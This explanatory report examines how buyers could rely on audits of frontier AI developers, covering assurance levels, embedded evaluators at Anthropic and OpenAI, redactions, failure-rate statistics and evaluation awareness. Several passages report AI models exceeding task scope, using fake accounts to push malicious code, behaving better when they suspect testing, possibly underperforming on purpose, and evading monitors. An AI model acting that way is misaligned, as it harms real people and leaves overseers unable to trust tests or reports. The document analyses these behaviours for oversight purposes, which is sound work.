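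Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit can be correct about the system it examined and still mislead people about the company. The auditor may examine a well-protected chatbot while the developer's own staff use a more dangerous model with fewer restrictions. A company may also protect its customers' accounts well but its model weights badly. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still help when software divides the same job into many small steps.

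The break-in at Hugging Face is an example of the first of these mistakes, since the OpenAI model involved was unreleased. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. An auditor who examined only the products the fifty companies buy would also have missed it.

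### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can both approve a company after doing very different amounts of work, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that buyers know how much confidence an audit supports. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical obstacles but also stand to benefit if auditing grows. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

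| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; interviews about who is responsible for what | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the system's internals; logs, incident and decision records; staff in several departments | Repeating a sample of the company's tests; comparing written policy with practice | About $1 million or more |
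| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety | Continuous monitoring of models and computing; review of major decisions as they happen | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs and short-notice visits to facilities | Testing chips for tampering; several audit teams working independently | Several million dollars a year |

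The next table paraphrases the paper's example conclusions and summarises what each level can detect.

| Level | Example conclusion | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Three weeks of tests gave no sign that the model can reliably help with new cyberattacks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed models; anything the company hides |
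| AAL-2 | The auditor reproduced the company's test results, and the company followed its release rules | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; practice that departs from policy | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Computing records rule out any undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Most concealment; major secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampering in the chip supply chain |
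| AAL-4 | Chip and log records confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on retraining, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks; unknown flaws in long-studied encryption |

A condition that only required vendors to admit an independent auditor would let them choose AAL-1, where the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. That would add little to conditions 1 and 4, which depend on whether those statements are true. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. It also includes a check, needed for condition 5, that the audited model is the one in service.

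Even an AAL-2 auditor assumes the company isn't actively deceiving it. A vendor that kept two sets of logs, as the shirt factory kept two sets of timecards, might well pass the audit.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that some recent assessments had already reached AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They wrote that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

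METR's recent work at Anthropic has important features of AAL-2, including staff inside the company and access to confidential documents and data. But each of its published reviews covers a single subject, whereas AAL-2 calls for a broader look at how the company operates. AAL-2 has arguably begun at one developer. AAL-3 requires authority to examine any system or decision over several years, and none of the terms published in 2026 go that far.

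### METR's pilot with four developers

METR's first assessment of several companies at once came out in May 2026. The pilot examined the risk that developers lose control of their own AI agents. The participants were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

The companies let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. METR reviewed other confidential evidence as well. It looked at what harm agents could do inside an AI company, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity.

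METR then wrote a private report for each company. *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, from backlist, explains that participants could approve which non-public evidence METR used. The published findings therefore drew on confidential material, but readers saw only the part the companies were willing to release.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun working inside the company. They have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

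Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic keeps some information secret because it could help malicious actors, and other information, such as details of its computing and training, because it is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

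The first major test of these terms came three weeks later with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. The speed matters because a company whose research suddenly accelerates may produce dangerous models before its safeguards are ready. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks.

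METR's access let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the report it published in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up but put it below a factor of two. In the confidential version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the confidential figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

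Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, so a buyer who read it carefully would have found nothing wrong. Only someone with both versions could have seen the omission. In a companion review of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

### What a buyer can learn from a redacted audit

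METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but reports that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

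These disclosures are valuable because readers can see where the gaps are. But the bank's specialists can't examine the missing evidence or decide whether they would have reached the same conclusion. This makes the audit itself a credence good, since they have to rely on METR's competence and honesty, and on its word that it has described every important redaction.

METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain. Another expert might have read the same material differently, so the bank has more reason to worry than if the evidence clearly pointed one way. Outsiders also can't repeat the analysis, because they can't see the evidence. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes report that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

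Cotra (2026), a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, raised a similar concern before the assessment appeared. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra thinks the science of losing control of AI is so young that companies rarely make claims an auditor could cleanly verify or falsify.

Redaction also causes a legal problem. If a vendor disputes a finding, an arbitrator will want the evidence behind it, which the published report leaves out. The contract would have to let the arbitrator read the full report in confidence.

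Checking many of the eight conditions requires much less secret evidence than estimating research speed does. An auditor can report that a vendor ran nine of the ten tests it promised to run before release, without revealing how any of them work. Redactions would therefore do less damage to a compliance review than they did to the November assessment.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would work inside the company. The table draws on the organisations' own announcements and on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

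| Assessor | Subject | Access | Expected publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Two reports |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect bad behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
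| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Versions of the model saved during the run, with transcripts and monitoring records | Independent publication, subject to OpenAI's general terms |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Findings as the work proceeds, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz observes that Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing, because its main readers are the researchers whose models the company studies.

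OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI had already listed time to fix findings among its principles for assessors. A delay gives OpenAI time to repair a security flaw before attackers read about it, but a hospital group that renewed its contract in the meantime wouldn't know about the flaw.

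Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI but uses its computing, devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee and can refuse requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will read the redacted parts.

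Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face. If Transluce found something similar in its pilot, the committee would learn of it but buyers would not. Transluce says the pilot's access isn't comparable to an employee's, and hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

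In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), other researchers said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

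The two descriptions are compatible. The four pilots let outsiders examine material that customers could never see, but they don't give anyone the general access that Altman described. The pilots cover alignment and monitoring, so none of them would satisfy condition 6 if the coalition wanted to check conditions 1 to 5. A vendor could truthfully say that it had admitted four independent assessors even if nobody had checked who could copy its weights.

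### Whether staff can speak freely

Auditors learn a lot from talking to employees, who Von Arx says "help you find your blind spots". For example, someone who works with a monitoring system every day may know that it fails on Sundays, which an outsider would not learn from reading its manual.

OpenAI lets Apollo Research speak freely only with employees it has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

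Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for two days, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish what it found. If it couldn't access the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over whether evidence that might embarrass it is published.

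Employees had a recent reason to be careful. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said its investigation found that the three had broken policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of communication.

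The three also wrote that they feared that messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't settle which account is right, since the evidence is largely internal messages. The effect on auditors depends less on which account is right than on what the remaining employees believe. An engineer who thinks colleagues lost their jobs over contact with METR may say less to the next assessor, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. Workers at the shirt factory faced a similar choice when auditors asked about their hours.

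The coalition could require the vendor to let the auditor interview any employee in private, and to promise in writing not to punish anyone for answering the auditor's questions. The promise needs to cover confidential information, because a general right to speak about safety is of little use if almost all the relevant facts are secret. Employees would still have to keep that information secret from everyone else.

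### The dispute over METR's independence

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes without qualification that it is not. The essay appeared in September, after Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators but before it announced METR's terms.

Gyges' most serious objection is that accountants with personal ties like METR's would have to withdraw from an audit. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs.

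The essay also questions METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, meaning free use of their models. Gyges points out that tokens are the labs' main product and could be worth millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation, which had received money from Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

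METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens", and that it can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. Its donors are varied, and METR's *Updates* record commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026, so it doesn't depend on any AI company's fee. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

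METR has also criticised Anthropic publicly. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and described significant problems with the survey behind it. In March, a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems found several new vulnerabilities. These cases are good evidence that friendships and free tokens don't prevent METR from publishing unwelcome findings, but they can't show whether METR has softened other findings.

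METR's record doesn't resolve two of Gyges' other objections. One is that METR is too small. It told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. If five vendors each needed a team of six, that would take 30 people, nearly all of METR's staff, including those who do other jobs.

The other objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. A bank can't expel a government examiner, and the examiner has the legal power to demand documents. METR's right to publish is useful while it has access, but METR knows that a company could decline to renew that access after a damaging report. Gyges considers this the least important objection. It may be the most important for buyers, because they can act on it. They can't influence who METR's staff are friends with, but they can write a contract under which a vendor loses business if it expels an auditor.

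### What fifty buyers could pay for

AAL-2 audits cost about $1 million each, so auditing five vendors would cost about $5 million, or $100,000 for each of the fifty companies. A company that commissioned the same audits alone would pay the full $5 million, and the vendors might not allow it. The table divides the costs of other levels the same way, using $3 million a year as an example where Brundage and colleagues say several million.

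| Level | Five vendors | Each of fifty buyers |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $1.5 million to $3 million | $30,000 to $60,000 |
| AAL-2 | $5 million or more | $100,000 or more |
| AAL-3 | $15 million a year | $300,000 a year |

The real cost of AAL-2 is probably higher, because vendors change their models often and each major release would need at least a partial repeat of the audit. Members could split the bill in proportion to their AI spending, so that a small hospital pays less than a large bank.

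For that money, the fifty companies could hire the auditor themselves. The auditor would then have less reason to please the vendor, as in the Gujarat trial. This would also meet one of the AAL-3 requirements, that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit. METR already meets that requirement because donors fund it, but those donors don't answer to buyers.

The client also chooses the questions. METR studies whether AI might escape human control, and it can study whatever it considers most important. The fifty companies would want METR or another auditor to check the incident log against the fifteen-day deadline, and to check whether the filters in service are the ones testers examined. If the auditor asked all five vendors the same questions, members could also compare the answers.

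Access to the unredacted report is perhaps the largest gain. The coalition could appoint a few specialists who sign confidentiality agreements, read the full version on the auditor's premises and tell members whether the evidence supports the findings. The public might still see a redacted version. Anthropic's worry about helping rival developers applies less to a hospital's security specialist, but some members may be developing their own AI, and the coalition would have to exclude their staff from this role.

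Vendors could also reasonably insist on background checks for auditors and on keeping the most sensitive files on their own premises. An auditor that works at five AI companies holds secrets that both competitors and criminals would want. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. A vendor should have to give a reason for rejecting a particular auditor, because an unlimited right to reject auditors would in effect let it choose its own.

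Buyers have conflicts of interest as well. A failed audit would be expensive for a bank that has built its customer service around one vendor's model, so the bank might prefer a less thorough auditor. Assigning auditors at random from an approved list would limit both sides' influence, if there are enough qualified auditors to fill the list.

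## How far alignment and catastrophic risk can be measured

An auditor inside a company can examine what has already happened there, such as which tests the staff ran and when. Conditions 7 and 8 require the vendor to keep catastrophic risk below a stated level and to supply an aligned model. Whether the vendor meets them depends mostly on what the model will do later, so the coalition has to judge a very large number of future uses from a limited number of past ones.

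### How many trials it takes to rule out a rare failure

Suppose a vendor wants to show that its model takes a dangerous action in fewer than one task in a million. Testers give the model n tasks, and it completes them all safely. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

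| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 4,000 | About 1 in 1,300 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The fifty companies could therefore learn very little about a one-in-a-million failure from the 4,000 questions they could pool each month. A vendor could run three million trials on its computers, but somebody has to decide whether each result was safe. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 125 people. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million.

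A promise of no more than one dangerous action per million tasks is also weak for a heavily used model. If customers give the model ten million tasks a day, that rate allows ten dangerous actions a day.

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. The usual target for software that can crash an airliner is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that testing cannot establish reliability at that level. In their analysis, if a program has run for t hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance of another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of ten more is 99%, but the chance of a million more is about 0.1%.

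Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as the record of similar programs and the quality of the development process. They concluded that it could add some confidence but nowhere near enough to close the gap.

Combining several safeguards reduces the testing needed only if the vendor can assume that they fail independently. In that case, if a model misbehaves in one task in 10,000 and a separate monitor misses one case of misbehaviour in 100, the combined rate is one unnoticed failure in a million tasks, and the vendor can test each part with far fewer than three million trials. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined the same idea for aircraft that run several separately written programs at once. Demonstrating that the programs fail independently takes as much testing as the method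 was supposed to save.

Independence is even harder to assume for AI, because a model that misbehaves may also hide what it did. If the monitor misses half of the actual cases, the rate of unnoticed failures is one in 20,000, fifty times the calculated figure.

### Which trials to count

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use. The incidents of 2026 show how much a failure rate depends on the choice of trials.

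In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on a cybersecurity exercise with Claude Mythos 5. Testers asked the model to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

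Anthropic found much lower rates in searches of its own records. In the wider search, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic filtered 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged.

| Set of transcripts | Serious cases found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's exercise with Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | About 1 in 5 |
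| Anthropic's first search | 3 of about 141,000 | About 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts flagged in the wider search | 4 of 9.2 million | About 1 in 2.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 4 of 481 million | About 1 in 120 million |

The rows cover different models and tasks, and most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign that the model could reach anyone else's system. A vendor and a critic could truthfully cite rates of one in 120 million and one in five, respectively. The hospital group can't learn from either figure how often the model would exceed its instructions in a hospital. A condition that sets a maximum failure rate therefore has to name the tasks to be tested, and the result applies only to similar tasks.

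### Tests that a model may recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell or suspect that it is being tested. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, running more trials doesn't help, because even three million would show only its best behaviour.

Passing an alignment test can lower the chance that a model is misaligned by only a few percentage points. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of hidden misalignment. Aligned models pass the test 95% of the time, and misaligned models pass it 60% of the time because some of them recognise it. Out of 1,000 such models, 855 of the 900 aligned ones pass, as do 60 of the 100 misaligned ones. Of the 915 that pass, 60 are misaligned, so a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 6.6%.

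The coalition learns much more from a failed test. Of the 85 models that fail, 45 are aligned and 40 are misaligned, so a failure raises the chance that a model is misaligned to 47%.

| Share of misaligned models that pass | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Chance of misalignment after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 60% | 6.6% | 47% |
| 95%, the same as aligned models | 10% | 10% |

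The test in the last row is worthless, but nobody knows which row describes a real test. To find out, researchers would need a collection of models known to have hidden misalignment. They can train misaligned models on purpose and see how many the test catches, but misalignment they introduced may be easier to find than misalignment that arose by accident.

Repeating the test may not help either. If each result were independent, passing five tests would lower the chance of misalignment to about 1%. But if misaligned models that can detect one test can detect all of them, passing the other four adds almost no evidence.

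Developers' own publications from 2026 suggest that this is a practical problem. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing the suspicion down. Anthropic's researchers found this by examining the model's internal processing, and a tester who read only its written reasoning would have missed it. According to Upstox, Anthropic also found a "moderate effect" on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6, which generally complied better with safety expectations when it suspected it was being tested. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz quoted it in November, the model showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation than its predecessor did.

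When a model suspects it is being tested, it may behave well because of the test, or because it is aligned and would have behaved that way anyway. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the cybersecurity exercise, and XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If the developer and a government institute can't settle that question, an arbitrator probably can't either.

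### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

No test can measure catastrophic risk directly, because the catastrophe has not happened, so a developer can only argue from things it can measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is a 186-page example. It covers misalignment, automated research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons, and describes the situation as of 15 July. Anthropic's two most capable models were then Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2.

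The part on misalignment splits the risk by whether the misalignment is known and how widely it appears. Pervasive misalignment affects a model's behaviour in many situations, so testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in narrow circumstances that testers may never create. For each kind, the risk is the probability that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent.

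Anthropic then makes eight claims. The objections in the table come mainly from *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critique in which Mowshowitz accepts several of the conclusions but finds many of the arguments weak.

| Claim, shortened | Objection or difficulty |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | The evidence comes from tests, which a model with such capabilities might recognise |
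| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | This is reasonable only if smaller harms don't count |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Evaluation awareness could undermine the alignment tests more than Anthropic allows |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | The argument rests mostly on past experience |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Staff already tolerate some misbehaviour, so a serious case may not stand out |
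| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown, pervasive misalignment | If the misalignment went unnoticed, the safeguards probably missed it too |
| 7. The list of ways a catastrophe could happen is sufficient | Dealing with eight listed dangers says little about an unlisted one |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Someone could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much greater harm |

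Claim 1 matters most. Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean roughly the ability to plan or carry out misbehaviour without leaving signs that its staff would detect. Several later claims assume that someone would have noticed any misalignment, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledges many of them would fail if Claim 1 were false.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose the chance of hidden, context-dependent misalignment is 5%, the chance that it would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it is 2%, and safeguards fail 10% of the time. The risk is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the model is good at hiding. Clean tests are less reassuring, so the chance of misalignment might be 20%, and monitors miss more, so safeguards might fail 60% of the time. The risk becomes 24 in 10,000. One mistaken assumption about the model's ability to hide changes two of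 the three factors at once, which is the problem Butler and Finelli described in aircraft software.

Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument:

- Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.
- Evaluation awareness might be more common than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

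Each of these would weaken the tests and the safeguards together. Anthropic deserves credit for stating them, but an auditor can't confirm any of the four from a log.

Anthropic rated the misalignment risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. According to Mowshowitz, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because of the year's cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz leans towards "medium" and observes that the ratings have no strict definitions. People who agree on all the evidence can therefore choose different ratings.

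Ratings can also change after the fact. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written from a cybersecurity viewpoint, describes how Anthropic raised an earlier rating for one category of chemical and biological risk after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use. Suppose a contract signed in March required a rating of "very low" in that category. According to its own report, the vendor would have met the condition in March. By August it would have concluded that it had never met the condition, and the bank would have had no way to know this in the months between.

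### Why METR agreed with the rating

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who call their work "relatively lightweight". The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and predated METR's current, wider access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

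METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think that the monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

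A buyer who read only that an independent evaluator agreed with the "low" rating would miss most of this. In May, METR similarly criticized Anthropic's February report. Although the report's evidence was weak, METR agreed that the risk from automated R&D was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because there were no public reports of the model automating any key field of research.

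An argument that a model is too limited to be dangerous is easier to check than an argument that it is aligned. If a model can't carry out a month-long project without getting stuck, testers can usually see it fail, although a model could also underperform on purpose. But the argument stops holding as models improve, and it is already becoming harder to make. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. METR still judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but METR had to base this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

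Five months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Anthropic has the same difficulty. Its best task-based tests for automated R&D have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show how much better a new one is. Developers and evaluators can write harder tasks, but for now the best-supported reason to think the risk is low is also the one most likely to stop being true.

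### A warning threshold that may already have been crossed

A coalition might avoid undefined words such as "low" by choosing a numerical threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D is met when the automation of AI research doubles the pace of AI progress compared with the period before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic treats this as an early warning of a much more extreme and dangerous acceleration, in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that effective scale grows at least a thousandfold in a year.

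METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) concluded that the models of 15 July might already have crossed this threshold. This is compatible with METR's agreement that the catastrophic risk was low, since a warning is supposed to come before the danger.

METR had much better access for this review than for the October one, but still could not say definitely from the evidence whether the models had crossed the line. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The uncertainty range, about 1.3 to 3 times, was too wide to show whether the pace had doubled.

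The threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, so even a precise measurement of the pace would not show whether it has been crossed. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, but the exact share matters. Suppose progress has exactly doubled. If AI accounts for 60% of the increase, then on a simple count it has raised the pace by a factor of 1.6, which is below the threshold. If AI accounts for all of the increase, the threshold has been reached. Determining AI's share requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. Buyers of renewable electricity face the same problem when they try to show that their purchases led to generation that would not have happened otherwise.

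Informed people also disagree. Cotra read METR's report and Anthropic's framework and thought the models appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

A contract that depended on the true rate of acceleration would therefore lead to a long argument between experts. It would be easier to enforce a contract that depended on a named evaluator's published opinion. An arbitrator can't determine how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, but can read the review of 5 November and see that METR considered it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. The coalition would be trusting METR's judgment, and the contract would have to say so.

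### Cotra's case for producing evidence first

Cotra thinks the problem is more basic than badly worded thresholds. In the September essay on transparent evidence, Cotra argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims while those claims are so imprecise. No company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the model better behaved or merely taught it to do well on the benchmark.

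Cotra thinks the field first needs much more concrete evidence about the risk and how companies manage it. She thinks outside investigators should behave like scientists, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong, looking for inventive ways to test them, and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as they can.

Cotra gives three reasons for publishing it:

- Other developers could repeat the work on their own models. Rivals rarely share such details privately, so they learn mostly from each other's public documents.
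- Scientists outside the industry could take part in setting standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but gain less than a company's employees do from moving fast.
- Readers could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one.

Cotra uses METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face as an example of how far such measurement can go. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra believes a careful reader can interpret the result about as well as the investigators can.

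Cotra's argument is strong against condition 8. If a coalition hired an auditor to verify the claim "Our model is aligned", it would get only an opinion, because there is no agreed observation that would show the claim to be false. The argument is weaker against the earlier conditions. A claim that 20 people can copy the weights is already precise enough to check, and Cotra does not object to checking such claims.

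Buyers may also be able to demand safety claims before the evidence for them exists. Apollo Research wants evaluators to start from developers' specific safety claims, and a demand for such claims may persuade a developer to collect the evidence. Anthropic's eight claims are a modest example. They are imprecise, but once Anthropic had written them down, METR and Mowshowitz could identify the missing evidence.

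### What alignment tests have revealed

Alignment tests are still useful because, as the worked example shows, the coalition can learn a great deal from a failure even when it would learn little from a pass.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Holding back a finished model costs a developer money, so this is good evidence that OpenAI took the results seriously and that the tests could detect something.

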